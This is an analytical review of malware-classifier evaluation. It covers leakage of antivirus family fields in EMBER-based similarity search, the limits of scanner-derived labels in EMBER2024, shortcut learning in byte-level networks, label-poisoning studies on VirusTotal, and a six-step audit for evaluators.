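| K | Calculated average, either class | Reported, benign | Reported, malicious | Spread, benign: calculated / reported | Spread, malicious: calculated / reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.16 / 0.11 | 0.16 / 0.13 |
| 10 | 9.72 | 9.86 | 9.78 | 0.52 / 0.41 | 1.62 / 1.41 |
| 50 | 48.61 | 49.21 | 48.86 | 1.16 / 1.20 | 8.10 / 7.29 |
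| 100 | 97.22 | 98.33 | 97.70 | 1.64 / 1.83 | 16.2 / 14.70 |

One bit nearly reproduces the results of the whole model, including the averages and a spread that is eight times as large for malicious queries as for benign ones at K = 100. It also explains why the model with the field does almost as well at K = 100 as at K = 10. If neighbours are random members of a large group, including more distant ones makes no difference. Without the field, the share of same-label neighbours falls from 89% at K = 1 to 72% at K = 100, as expected if the nearest files are the most alike.

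The reported averages are all slightly higher than the calculated ones, probably because the static features still help a little. A benign query had 1.67 malicious neighbours on average, compared with a calculated 2.78.

The class sizes may explain some of this difference. For both models, the overall query average is closer to the benign average than the malicious one, which implies that about 54% of the queries were benign. If the searched files had the same mix, the calculation would give 97.6 for benign queries and 97.2 for malicious ones, which are closer to the reported 98.33 and 97.70 and in the same order.

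### The malicious files with benign neighbours

The spread for malicious queries contains more information. If scores must lie between 0 and 100 and average 97.70, their standard deviation cannot exceed

√(97.70 × 2.30) = 14.99,

and it reaches this limit only if every query scores either 0 or 100. The reported value is 14.70. Nearly all the errors must therefore come from a few malicious files whose neighbours are almost all benign.

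It is possible to estimate how many such files there are without using the tag counts at all. Suppose a share *q* of malicious queries have only *m* malicious neighbours, and the rest have 100. The reported average and standard deviation then require

*q* × (100 − *m*) = 2.30

*q* × (1 − *q*) × (100 − *m*)² = 14.70² = 216.1.

Dividing the second equation by the first gives (1 − *q*) × (100 − *m*) = 93.95. Adding the first equation gives 100 − *m* = 96.25, so *m* is about 3.8 and *q* is 2.4%. The figures for K = 10 and K = 50 also give a *q* of 2.4%. In the dataset, 2.9% of malicious files have no family name. The two estimates are close, given that the first comes from search results and the second from counting blank fields.

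The few malicious files in EMBER without a family name matter most for practical use, because a new malicious file has no family name either. If the search treated a new file like these, about 96 of its 100 nearest neighbours would be benign, and an analyst would see strong but false evidence that the file was harmless. Without the family field, the average malicious query had 32 benign neighbours.

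The comparison is inexact because the 32 is an average over all malicious queries. Malware that many scanners detect without agreeing on a name is unusual, and it may be hard to match even when the model has no family field. Prasad and Chawla could check this by reporting both models' scores separately for malicious files with and without names.

### Which family field they used

The paper leaves some doubt about which field was the extra input. Prasad and Chawla write that they used the EMBERSim dataset, which adds new AVClass2 tags to the original family names. But they count 3,226 distinct values, which matches the number of families Joyce and colleagues had found in EMBER's original field, while the new tags include only 1,219 families.

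The scores are also consistent with a search based on the original field. Scanners had given new tags to 21,208 of the benign files, and a search based on those tags would return mostly malicious neighbours for these files. The one-bit calculation would then give an average of 92.8 for benign queries, with a spread of about 21, but the reported values are 98.33 and 1.83.

### High scores without the field

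A high score does not prove that a model had access to the family name. Prasad and Chawla also trained a neural network to detect malware and represented each file by 128 numbers from one of its inner layers. When they compared files by the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between these numbers, label homogeneity at K = 100 was 94.51.

Prasad and Chawla do not say outright that they excluded the family field from the network's inputs, but the network's accuracy suggests that they did. The one-column rule based on the original family field is right for 98.6% of the labelled files, while the network was right for only 96.04%. The paper's main XGBoost detector, whose performance they attribute to static features, was 97.76% accurate, also below the rule. They report no detection accuracy for a model that had the field, so their experiment shows how much the field changes a similarity search,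 but the field's effect on detection has to be calculated.

A third method used an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input into a few numbers and rebuild the input from them. This one compressed 256 inputs to 64 numbers and then to eight. It was trained on a quarter of the labelled data, without using the labels. Prasad and Chawla then compared files by these eight numbers to find neighbours. Label homogeneity at K = 100 was 79.19.

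Surprisingly, this method did better than the XGBoost model without the family field, which had learned from the labels and still scored only 71.69. That score seems low for such an accurate classifier, and a weak starting point leaves more room for improvement. If a search already scored 94.51, like the neural network's, adding the field could raise its score by only three or four points before it reached the 98 that the field seems to allow. The 26-point rise is real for this model, but other models may gain much less.

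### Distances between leaf numbers

One possible reason for the low score is how the search compared leaves, which Prasad and Chawla describe in two ways. In their methods section, they say they used Euclidean distance for all similarity measurements so that every type of model was treated alike. In their results section, they refer to XGBoost's "native leaf-overlap similarity", which counts shared leaves, as EMBERSim does.

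The choice could matter a great deal, because leaf numbers are only names. Suppose three files reach these leaves in three trees:

| File | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Y | 8 | 8 | 60 |
| Z | 9 | 9 | 9 |

X shares two of its three leaves with Y and none with Z, so Y is its nearest neighbour by leaf similarity. Z is its nearest neighbour by Euclidean distance, at 1.7 compared with 52 for Y.

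Another result in the paper suggests that this problem is serious. Prasad and Chawla trained models to recognise the 200 most common families, then checked how well the families separated under Euclidean distance. They used the silhouette score, which for each file is

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*).

Here *a* is a file's average distance to other files in its family, and *b* is its average distance to files in the nearest other family. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means a file is closer to another family than to its own. XGBoost identified the right family for 90.55% of files but had a silhouette score of −0.47. The neural network was right for 80.15% and scored 0.33. The paper concludes that an accurate classifier can still separate families poorly by Euclidean distance. A likely explanation for XGBoost's negative score is that arithmetic on leaf numbers has little meaning.

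If the main comparison also used Euclidean distance, the 71.69 figure understates how well the trees group files without the family field. The comparison between the two XGBoost models would still be fair, since both would have used the same distance, but the field could have a smaller effect with a better one.

### Borrowed and misprinted figures

Prasad and Chawla also report that learned methods reach about 80% label homogeneity, compared with about 40% for the fuzzy hash ssdeep, but the 40% comes from a different experiment. They acknowledge that they could not run ssdeep, because it needs the original files and EMBER supplies only features. Every number in their ssdeep table is the same as in the table that Corlătescu and colleagues had published for EMBERSim.

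Two rows of the autoencoder table contain impossible values. For malicious queries, the table gives these averages and standard deviations:

| K | Printed average | Printed standard deviation | Average implied by the other columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.31 | 8.56 | 8.56 |
| 50 | 32.59 | 40.87 | 40.87 |

The standard deviations printed for K = 10 and K = 50 are impossible, because scores between 0 and 10 cannot have a standard deviation above 5, and scores between 0 and 50 cannot have one above 25. At K = 10, benign queries average 8.44 and all queries average 8.50, so with equal numbers of benign and malicious queries, the malicious queries must average 8.56, which is the number printed as the standard deviation. The same happens at K = 50. The printed averages also appear in the ssdeep table, so the correct averages were evidently moved one column to the right and replaced by two numbers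 from that table. The row for K = 100 is consistent, so the 79.19 is unaffected. The averages and standard deviations in the XGBoost tables are also consistent.

### Whether EMBERSim used the family field

Prasad and Chawla also claim that EMBERSim's own classifier relied on the AVClass field during training. If so, EMBERSim's near-perfect scores would come largely from leakage. They base this claim on their own experiment, where their results "closely mirror" those of EMBERSim when they included the field and were much lower when they left it out.

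This would be good evidence if the two experiments differed only in that field. In fact they differ in many ways:

| | Prasad and Chawla | EMBERSim |
|---|---|---|
| Trees | 100 | 2,048 |
| Maximum depth | chosen by cross-validation, value not given | 17 |
| Training and test files | random split | split by date |
| Distance | described as both Euclidean and leaf overlap | leaf overlap |
| Score at K = 1 | 0.89 without the field, 0.99 with it | 1.00, probably because files matched themselves |

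Test files from the same months as the training files are easier to match, so the random split should have helped Prasad and Chawla. It cannot explain why their score without the field was so much lower than EMBERSim's. The number and depth of the trees might explain the gap, since a larger ensemble can make finer distinctions between files, and so might the distance used. Self-matching matters at K = 1 but hardly changes the score at K = 100.

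The results are also less alike than they first appear. At K = 100, 5.5% of EMBERSim's neighbours had the wrong label, compared with 2.0% for the model with the family field. The difference for benign queries is more informative, because no benign file has a name in the original field, so a model that relies on the field should give nearly all benign queries similar scores. The spread of these scores was 1.83 when Prasad and Chawla included the field, but 16.01 for EMBERSim. EMBERSim's share of benign neighbours also fell from 96.8% at K = 10 to 92.8% at K = 100, whereas a leaked field should have kept it almost constant.

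EMBERSim's scores look much more like those of the neural network:

| Model, at K = 100 | Benign | Malicious | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost with the family field | 98.33 (1.83) | 97.70 (14.70) | 98.04 (10.12) |
| EMBERSim | 92.80 (16.01) | 96.28 (13.22) | 94.53 (14.79) |
| Neural network | 94.54 (15.04) | 94.48 (16.99) | 94.51 (16.04) |

EMBERSim's classifier had a ROC AUC (the chance that a malicious file scores above a benign one) of 0.9966, slightly lower than the 0.9971 that Prasad and Chawla obtained from static features. With the original field, a classifier could rank 97.1% of malicious files above every benign file. If it ranked the remaining malicious files as well as EMBERSim's classifier ranked malware in general, its AUC would be about 0.9999. But the remaining files may be harder to rank than average, so an AUC of 0.9966 does not rule out that EMBERSim's classifier used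 the field.

The newer AVClass2 tags are harder to exclude from the scores alone. For benign queries at K = 100, the one-bit calculation with those tags gives 92.8%, the same as EMBERSim's result. This is probably a coincidence, because the calculation also gives 92.8% for malicious queries and for every other K, which does not fit EMBERSim's results. But a model that combined noisy tags with static features could produce many different patterns of scores.

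The descriptions of EMBERSim do not support the claim. Corlătescu and colleagues write that they used "all the conventional features from the original implementation", and they list the family tags separately from EMBER's eight groups of features. They present the new tags as reference data for evaluating the search. A later account by Corlătescu and colleagues also refers to the original features. The mention of eight feature groups makes it unlikely that this phrase covers every field in an EMBER record, including the family name.

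The published instructions also suggest that the field stayed out of the features. According to CrowdStrike's *embersim-databank*, the project's code repository, users first extract features with EMBER's code. That code, which Elastic maintained, leaves family names out of its output. A separate EMBERSim script then adds the AVClass results to a metadata table, which the evaluation uses to compare families.

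The instructions do not list the columns used in training, and the team may have run something different. The training script, xgboost_trainer.py, and the data the team gave it would settle the question, but Prasad and Chawla cite neither. Their claim remains unproven, and the published scores and descriptions make it unlikely to be true of the original family field.

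## What remains after the antivirus field is removed, 2025 and 2026

Deleting the family name and the detection count from a classifier's inputs stops it from copying the label from those fields, but the labels still come from antivirus scanners. Training still teaches the classifier to predict scanner verdicts, and the test still measures how often its predictions match them.

When the test labels come from scanners, a correct prediction counts as an error wherever the scanners are wrong. Suppose scanners mislabel 300 of 10,000 test files. A classifier that reproduces every scanner verdict scores 100%, although it is right about only 97% of the files. A classifier that is right about all 10,000 scores 97%. The test ranks the worse classifier first, and adding more files labeled the same way would not change the order.

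A second labelling tool helps only if it makes different mistakes. *AndroTruth* compares family names from expert reports with those from two tools that both use VirusTotal results. Of the 7,243 malicious Android apps that both tools named, both gave the right name for 55.71% and both gave a wrong name for 33.19%. When the tools give the same wrong name, their agreement makes it look correct.

The scanners may also rely on shortcuts. According to CrowdStrike's post *EMBER2024*, most of the products behind that dataset's labels already use machine learning. A classifier trained on their verdicts is partly learning from other classifiers, and it may learn their shortcuts along with useful patterns.

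### Three ways to agree with a scanner

A classifier can match scanner verdicts because both respond to real malicious traits. A program that records keystrokes, captures the screen and sends data to a remote server has traces of this behaviour in its code and imported functions. The open-source tool capa, which Rudd and colleagues used to compare what programs can do, can find these traces. According to the documentation page *EMBER2024 Dataset*, the 2024 edition of EMBER now includes capa results for its Windows and Linux programs, with entries such as "log keystrokes via polling". Remote-support software also captures the screen, so a single entry is weak evidence of malware. But a classifier that relies on combinations of such traits has a fair chance of recognising malware that scanners miss.

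A classifier can also learn incidental patterns that set off scanners, such as the disguised code in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. Raff and Nicholas warn that scanners can have a much higher false positive rate on harmless packed files, so a classifier may learn to treat packing as a sign of malware.

A classifier can also learn artefacts of how people collected the files. Dataset builders often get malware from one place and harmless programs from another, and the two groups may differ in ways unrelated to harm. Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026) measured two such differences in *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*. Their malware came from public collections, and their harmless files came mainly from software packages and a Windows installation image. The compilation year recorded in a program separated the two groups with a ROC AUC of 0.83, and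 the name of the tools used to build it gave 0.78 to 0.80. Deleting scanner output would leave both shortcuts in place.

Basciano and colleagues removed dates, tool names, scanner output and other obvious giveaways from their descriptions of the files, and matched the harmless files to the malware by program type. A classifier that used only the remaining facts still reached a ROC AUC of 0.9901 on malware newer than its training data. Subtler giveaways may have remained, since the harmless files and the malware still came from different places. At a strict false positive rate of 0.1%, their best system detected only 59.15% of the malware.

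### How EMBER2024 labels its files

The 2024 edition of EMBER has clean inputs, labels from antivirus scanners, and a separate set of malware that the scanners at first missed. It covers 3,238,315 files first submitted to VirusTotal between 24 September 2023 and 14 December 2024. Most are Windows programs, and the rest are Android apps, Linux programs and PDF documents.

The dataset's creators fetched each file's scan report within a day of its submission and again at least 90 days later. They made sure every apparently harmless file was scanned again at least 30 days after submission, and labelled it benign if no scanner detected it then. They labelled a file malicious if it was detected by at least five products with no known relationship, such as a shared scanning engine or a common owner. A file with eight detections could therefore miss the threshold if most of them came from related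 products. The creators discarded files that met neither condition.

They then drew equal numbers of malicious and benign files in each format for each of 64 weeks. The submission date therefore doesn't help predict the label, whereas the month did in the 2018 edition.

Each record still contains antivirus-derived fields alongside the raw features. The example printed in *EMBER2024* has a detection ratio of "64/75", the family "wannacry" and the behaviour tag "ransomware", followed by byte statistics, strings and headers. If a researcher used the whole record as model input, the rule "malicious if the detection ratio is above zero" would correctly label every file in the training and test sets.

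The family name still identifies most malicious files, though a smaller share than in the 2018 edition. Of the 1,616,000 malicious files in the training and test sets, 1,356,182 have a family name, and no benign file does. The rule "malicious if there is a family name" would therefore have a recall of 83.9%, no false positives and an accuracy of 92.0%. Its recall in the 2018 edition was 97.1%. The lower detection threshold probably explains most of the difference, although the new edition also uses a different naming tool, ClarAVy.

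The official benchmark uses none of these fields as inputs. It is a tree ensemble that takes up to 2,568 numbers computed from each file. It was trained on files from the first 52 weeks and tested on files from the last 12 weeks.

### Malware that every scanner first missed

The dataset also has a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files, separate from the training and test sets. No scanner on VirusTotal detected these files at first, but when they were rescanned at least 30 days later, enough scanners detected them for them to count as malicious. A further test used 2,709 malicious files from the test set, belonging to 75 families that do not appear in the training data.

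They combined each group of malware with the same 303,000 benign test files:

| Malware in the test | Malicious files | Share of all files | ROC AUC | Precision-recall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 303,000 | 50% | 0.9969 | 0.9971 |
| First missed by every scanner | 6,315 | 2.0% | 0.9542 | 0.5722 |
| New families | 2,709 | 0.9% | not given | 0.8992 |

(One passage of *EMBER2024* gives the first ROC AUC as 0.9949, but the results table and the discussion both have 0.9969.)

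The precision-recall AUC summarises how precision changes as a more lenient cut-off raises recall. A perfect ordering scores 1, and a random ordering scores the share of malware in the test, which is 0.5 for the ordinary test and 0.02 for the challenge set. The challenge-set score of 0.5722 is therefore far better than guessing.

The share of malware also affects a good classifier's score. If malware makes up a share π of the files, then

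precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate).

At a false positive rate of 1%, the benchmark classifier detects 94.48% of ordinary malware. With equal numbers of malicious and benign files, its precision is 99%. If malware were as rare as in the challenge test, its precision would be 66% with the same recall, because there would be far fewer true detections but still 3,030 false alarms. At the malware share in the new-family test, its precision would be 46%. Some of the fall from 0.9971 to 0.5722 is therefore due to the smaller share of malware.

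Precision-recall AUC can be misleading when comparing formats with different shares of malware. On the challenge set, PDF documents are much harder for the benchmark than 64-bit Windows programs by ROC AUC, at 0.7804 compared with 0.9424. Its precision-recall AUC is nevertheless higher for the PDFs, at 0.6145 compared with 0.3214, because malware makes up about 12% of the files in the PDF test and only 1.3% in the Windows test.

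ROC AUC does not depend on the share of malware, so it gives a fairer comparison between the ordinary test and the challenge set. It falls from 0.9969 to 0.9542. This means that, on average, the classifier rates 4.6% of the benign files (about 13,900) as more suspicious than a challenge file, compared with 0.3% (about 940) for ordinary malware. The benign files are the same in both tests, so the whole difference comes from the malware. The mix of formats explains little of it, since the ROC AUC for Windows programs alone also falls, from 0.9982 to 0.9643.

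### How much of the drop is imitation

The classifier scored 0.8992 on the new families and 0.5722 on the challenge files. It had never trained on the new families, but scanners recognised them well enough to supply at least five detections and a family name, whereas they had failed to recognise the challenge files. Class balance cannot explain the gap, because the new families made up an even smaller share of their test than the challenge files did of theirs.

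One would expect this pattern from a classifier that has learned to imitate scanners and misses much of what they miss. Another possible explanation is that malware that evades about 70 products hides its purpose so well that any method that does not run the file would struggle to detect it. In that case, a classifier trained on perfect labels might do no better. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to train the same classifier on labels from another source and see whether it found more of the challenge files.

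The result for new families is also hard to interpret by itself. The dataset's creators conclude that detection clearly gets worse on them, but they report no ROC AUC, and part of the fall from 0.9971 again comes from the smaller share of malware. A simple control would be to test 2,709 randomly chosen ordinary malicious files against the same benign files.

The challenge set may be easier than it would be in practice because its files come from all 64 weeks, most of which belong to the training period. The classifier can therefore be tested on a challenge file from January 2024 after training on similar malware from March, with labels from the summer. The creators removed near-copies only if they came from the same week as the challenge file. A real detector in January would have had neither the later files nor the later labels. Miller and colleagues had measured this problem of temporal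 consistency.

The challenge set also contains only malware that scanners eventually caught. If scanners still missed a malicious file at the rescan, the file is labeled benign, and if a classifier correctly flags it, that detection counts as a false positive. EMBER2024 can therefore test whether a classifier predicts later scanner verdicts, but not whether it finds malware that scanners never detect.

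### Networks that rely on empty space

Some detectors are neural networks that take a program's raw bytes as input and learn which ones matter, so there is no list of features from which a researcher could delete a suspicious entry. *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza and colleagues, 2025) measured how much two such networks rely on parts of a file that should be irrelevant.

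The networks, MalConv and BBDNN, were both trained on EMBER. The team ran them on 210 malicious files, 30 from each of seven types, and 210 harmless files from a fresh installation of Windows 11. They focused on three regions: the DOS header, which is kept for compatibility with old systems; slack bytes, the unused space the compiler leaves between sections so that each starts at a regular position; and the overlay, which is anything appended after the last section. For comparison, they also measured the section that contains the program's code.

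Their method, integrated gradients, starts from an empty file and moves towards the real one in small steps, in this case 50. At each step, it measures how strongly the network's output would respond to a slight change in each input. For input number *i*, the attribution is

IG*ᵢ* = (real value − empty value) × average response along the path.

Perasso and colleagues squared these attributions, added them up within each region and divided by the total for the file. Squaring favours a few influential bytes over many weak ones, so one byte with an attribution of 1 counts as much as a hundred bytes with 0.1 each. The average shares were:

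| Network and files | DOS header | Slack bytes | Code | Rest of the file (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, harmless | 4.9% | 25.7% | 53.9% | 15.5% |
| MalConv, malicious | 7.1% | 9.1% | 51.1% | 32.7% |
| BBDNN, harmless | 2.3% | 40.8% | 48.0% | 8.9% |
| BBDNN, malicious | 2.7% | 11.2% | 55.3% | 30.8% |

The code had the largest share in every case, but for harmless files in BBDNN the empty space came close. The overlay's share was always zero. For BBDNN, this may be because it takes only the first 100 KB of a file as input, and 283 of the 420 files were longer. MalConv takes 1 MB, which only 100 files exceeded, so its zero needs another explanation.

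The high share for slack bytes in harmless files may reflect Windows more than harmless software in general. All 210 of these files came from the system folder of one operating system, and programs that one company builds with similar tools are likely to have similar padding. Malware authors can also hide material in unused space, so checking that it is empty can be useful. A large attribution to a region also does not prove that the verdict depends on it. To show that dependence, the team would have had to change the slack bytes and see whether the verdicts changed.

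The study provides good evidence that networks without any antivirus input can still give weight to bytes that never run, but it does not show why. The networks may be imitating scanners, but differences between the malicious and harmless training files seem a more likely cause, since padding depends on how a program was built.

### Testing on files from elsewhere

A classifier that relies on collection artefacts should do worse on files from another collection. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, trained 30 detectors, including versions of the same two networks, on about 600,000 files from EMBER's first edition. They tested them first on other files from EMBER and then on 125,921 files from a separate collection, with compilation dates from 2019 to 2022. The cut-off stayed the same, and the F1 scores were:

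| Detector | Other EMBER files | Later files from another source |
|---|---|---|
| Trees with EMBER features | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| BBDNN | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 |

Results on random EMBER test files therefore revealed very little about performance elsewhere. MalConv and the trees tied on the first test and were 26 points apart on the second. Part of the fall is due to changes in both malware and ordinary software between 2017 and 2022. The proportion of malware also varied between periods, which affects F1. The experiment changed the source and the date together, so it cannot show how much of the loss comes from collection artefacts.

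Two conflicting results cast doubt on using attributions to choose a detector. Perasso and colleagues subtracted the shares of the irrelevant regions from the share of the code, and MalConv scored 0.29 to BBDNN's 0.25. In the tests by Ponte and colleagues, however, BBDNN held up better. Two networks are too few to settle the question, and the two teams used different input lengths for MalConv.

*Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026) found that tree ensembles using EMBER's features depended similarly on the source of their training files. Models trained without the ERMDS dataset did much worse when tested on it, but adding it to the training data made them worse on SOREL-20M.

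### Scanner labels that outsiders can change

Anyone can submit files to VirusTotal, where dataset builders collect files and verdicts. Two teams tested what would happen if someone deliberately submitted files that scanners judge wrongly. Their results are also the clearest evidence that scanners and classifiers use different criteria.

In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) took harmless Android apps and added inert material that scanners associate with malware. They submitted 160 of the altered apps to VirusTotal, and scanners flagged every one, with an average of 13 detections from 62 products. AVClass assigned each app to the malware family of the added material. As a control, they submitted 20,284 harmless apps repackaged without additions, and no scanner flagged any of them.

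An average of 13 detections is enough for a malicious label under most thresholds researchers use. EMBER2024's rule would probably also label the app malicious, although that depends on how many of the 13 products are related. The alteration did not change the three sets of features that Lan and colleagues examined, so a classifier using those features would receive the same input as before, but with the opposite label.

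The verdicts also depended on where a scanner ran. Three phone antivirus products flagged one altered app that the same vendors' scanners on VirusTotal had not flagged.

To measure the effect on training, the team simulated the corruption in a collection of about 40,000 apps, without submitting more files. When 1% of the training apps had false labels of this kind, a neural network's detection rate fell from 54.9% to 43.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Its results varied widely between repeats, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain. A tree ensemble's detection rate fell only from 85.2% to 83.9%.

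Corruption aimed at one harmless app took far fewer files. At a false positive rate of 1%, five mislabelled variants of a popular app, or 0.015% of the training data, made four of five classifiers flag the genuine app in every repeat and the fifth flag it in 80% of repeats. The risk depends heavily on the cut-off, since two of the five never flagged the app at a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%.

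Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, found the same mismatch on Windows with 13 scanners and eight learned detectors. Changing less than one byte in ten thousand reversed a scanner's verdict on 91% of malicious files on average, but barely changed the features the detectors compute from those files. This can happen because a scanner may base its verdict on a short pattern in one place, whereas most detectors combine evidence from the whole file.

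A classifier can imitate scanners only to the extent that its own features capture their behaviour. When a verdict depends on a detail that the features do not record, the classifier cannot learn the scanner's reason. It learns to associate the label with the file's general appearance and applies it to similar files, including the unaltered original.

On VirusTotal, thirty altered harmless programs went from no detections to an average of 25.9. Thirty altered malicious programs went from an average of 52.4 to 29.4, still enough for a malicious label under the usual thresholds. Yang and colleagues therefore showed that someone could make harmless files look like malware on the real service, but they completely reversed malicious labels only with their own set of 13 scanners.

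They then trained the eight detectors on data that included mislabelled files related to 60 chosen programs. The files for each program made up 0.06% of the training data, or 3.7% for all 60 programs. On average, the detectors misclassified 92% of the 60 original programs. Both teams assumed that a dataset builder would collect the corrupted files, and neither found such corruption in an existing public dataset.

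An ordinary test would have shown almost no sign of the problem. The eight detectors' average F1 score on clean test files was 97.43% before the corruption and 97.37% after it.

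## How evaluators find and control the shortcut

Ordinary test scores can hide both leaked columns and false labels, so evaluators have to check for them deliberately, and published papers suggest that many do not. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 30 papers published at the four leading security conferences over the previous ten years. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten common faults, and every paper had at least three.

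The fault closest to target leakage is data snooping, or training a model on data it would not normally have in practice. According to a shorter account of the review, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (2024), 73% of the papers had this fault at least in part. A fifth clearly relied on spurious correlations, which are patterns that separate the classes but are unrelated to the security problem. The true share may be higher, because reviewers often could not judge this when a paper did not try to explain its model's decisions. The review did not count antivirus-derived fields separately, so it does not show how often they leak.

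Arp and colleagues also measured the effect of one such fault, taking harmless apps and malware from different sources. They trained Drebin, an Android malware detector, on harmless apps from Google Play and malware from Chinese app stores, and it detected 96.4% of the malware. When the malware also came from Google Play, it detected 84.6%. In the first experiment, the web address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because ten in eleven apps were harmless.

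### An audit in six steps

An audit can start with the cheapest checks, which narrow down what the later ones have to test.

| Step | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trace every column, and the label, to its source and time of creation | Fields computed from scan reports, and values that will not exist for a new file | Columns with wrong or missing documentation |
| 2. Score each column alone, including whether it is blank | A single column that nearly gives the answer | Columns that leak only in combination |
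| 3. Retrain without the suspect columns | How much of the score depends on them | Other leaks among the columns that remain |
| 4. Blank the suspect columns at test time | How the existing model would treat new files | Leaks that nobody thought to blank |
| 5. Inspect feature attributions | Columns the model relies on unexpectedly | Leaks hidden behind a correlated column |
| 6. Check neighbour searches for copies, chance agreement and family agreement | High scores that do not reflect related code | Errors in the family names themselves |

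Suppose a company wants to detect new Windows malware before any scanner has judged it. Its test set has 5,000 malicious files, each flagged by at least five scanners, and 5,000 benign files that no scanner flagged. The training set has the same mix. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Column | Source | Exists for a new file? | Accuracy alone | Accuracy from blanks alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
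| File size | The file | Yes | 58% | 50% |
| Number of imports | The file | Yes | 64% | 50% |
| Byte entropy | The file | Yes | 69% | 50% |
| Digital signature | The file | Yes | 66% | 50% |
| Compilation year | The file's header | Yes | 76% | 50% |
| Month first seen | Submission record | Yes | 50% | 50% |
| Family code | AVClass, from a scan 90 days later | No | 95% | 95% |
| Packer code | AVClass2, from the same scan | No | 90% | 90% |

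The packer code shows why the first step has to go beyond column names. Here, AVClass2 took the packing tool's name from antivirus detection names. The column still looks like a static feature, because software can often identify a packing tool from a program's bytes. Only the code that built the table, or its documentation, would show where the values came from.

The second step would catch both columns even without documentation. Of the 5,000 malicious files, 4,500 have a family code and 4,000 have a packer code, while no benign file has either. As in EMBER, checking whether the field is blank is enough to separate most malicious files from benign ones. The rule "malicious if there is a family code" is right for the 4,500 malicious files that have one and all 5,000 benign files, or 95% of the 10,000 files.

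A high score for a single column does not prove a leak, since a legitimate feature may be very informative. A column with a low score may still reveal the label when combined with another. For example, a table might store how many scanners returned a verdict and how many of them reported "undetected". Neither number alone reveals the detection count exactly, but subtracting the second from the first does, and the count determines the label. An evaluator can catch some of these cases by scoring all the columns from one source together.

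### Retraining and blanking

Next, the company retrains its model without the suspect columns. It also tests the original model with those columns blank, as they would be for a new file.

| Model and test | Malware caught | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight columns | 4,850 | 10 | 98.4% |
| Retrained without family code | 4,800 | 200 | 96.0% |
| Retrained without packer code | 4,850 | 100 | 97.5% |
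| Retrained without either | 4,500 | 500 | 90.0% |
| All eight columns, family code blank in the test | 4,250 | 10 | 92.4% |
| All eight columns, both codes blank in the test | 1,250 | 10 | 62.4% |

Removing the family code and the packer code together lowers the score by 8.4 points. Removing only the family code lowers it by 2.4, and removing only the packer code lowers it by 0.9. The separate drops add up to only 3.3 points because the classifier can still get much of the same information from whichever column remains. Evaluators should therefore remove all the columns from one source as a group before testing them one at a time.

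A model retrained on the other six columns can reach 90% accuracy. Blanking the codes shows, however, that the company's current model would catch only a quarter of new malware, because it learned to treat a file without either code as almost certainly benign. It raises very few false alarms for the same reason.

Arp and colleagues found a similar gap in software that identifies programmers from their code. The test programs came from a competition in which people paste in personal templates, much of which they never use. Removing the unused code from only the test files cut the accuracy of two methods by 48%. When the researchers also removed it from the training files and retrained, the losses were only 6% and 7%, which shows that the methods had relied heavily on the unused code but could learn to identify programmers without it.

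The compilation year needs a separate test because it may show which collection a file came from, as Basciano and colleagues found. It is not target leakage, since a new file also has a compilation year. Suppose the model without scanner columns scores 80% on files from another source, and 84% after retraining without the year. Including the year would then be harmful in practice, even if dropping it lowers the score on the original test set.

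### How one leak hides another

Feature attributions estimate how much each input contributes to a model's decisions. They can point to a leak nobody suspected but can mislead when two inputs carry the same information.

In the example, splitting the files by whether they have a family code gains 0.76 bits of information about the label, out of a possible 1. Splitting by packer code alone would gain 0.61 bits. But once a decision tree has split on the family code, the packer code can separate only 300 more malicious files from the rest, and its gain falls to 0.12 bits. An attribution based on these gains would rank the packer code far below the family code. If the evaluator deleted only the family code, the classifier would use the packer code instead for many of the same files, and accuracy would be 96.0%.

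Evaluators have to recompute attributions after each deletion. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023), a study of network traffic, describes results from the attribution methods LIME and SHAP as "necessary but not sufficient" to establish that a model has learned a shortcut.

### Checking a neighbour search

A neighbour search needs its own checks because it can score well by returning copies of the query. Suppose a malicious query's ten nearest results are the query itself, two exact copies and seven other files, six of them malicious. Its label homogeneity is nine out of ten. If the evaluator removes the query and its copies, and only one of the three files that replace them is malicious, the score falls to seven out of ten.

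Whether seven is good depends on what chance would give. If a share *p* of the collection is malicious, and the queries have the same mix, random neighbours match the query's label at an average rate of

*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Two files drawn at random share a label 50% of the time in a balanced collection, but 82% of the time if one file in ten is malicious. A search that uses static features without learning from the labels is a stronger baseline than random retrieval. In Prasad and Chawla's comparison, such a method beat the supervised trees when the trees had no family field.

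Family agreement can still be poor. If only two of the seven malicious neighbours belong to the query's family, the search has mostly found unrelated malware. Evaluators should calculate family agreement for malicious queries alone, to avoid EMBERSim's problem with files that have no tags. They also need family names that the model did not receive as inputs.

### The same checks on network traffic

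Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, applied several of these checks to published models that classify network traffic. One model detected attacks in CIC-IDS-2017, a public dataset of staged attacks and ordinary traffic. It took as input 4,480 bits from the headers of each connection's first five packets and reached an F1 score of 0.999.

The team wrote a tool called Trustee, which trains a small decision tree to imitate a complicated model so that a person can read its main rules. For this model, the top rules used bits of the time-to-live field, a counter that starts at a value such as 64 or 128 and falls by one at each router. The dataset's creators had launched the attacks from outside the network and generated ordinary traffic inside it. The counter therefore helped to indicate whether a packet came from outside the network, and so whether it belonged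 to an attack.

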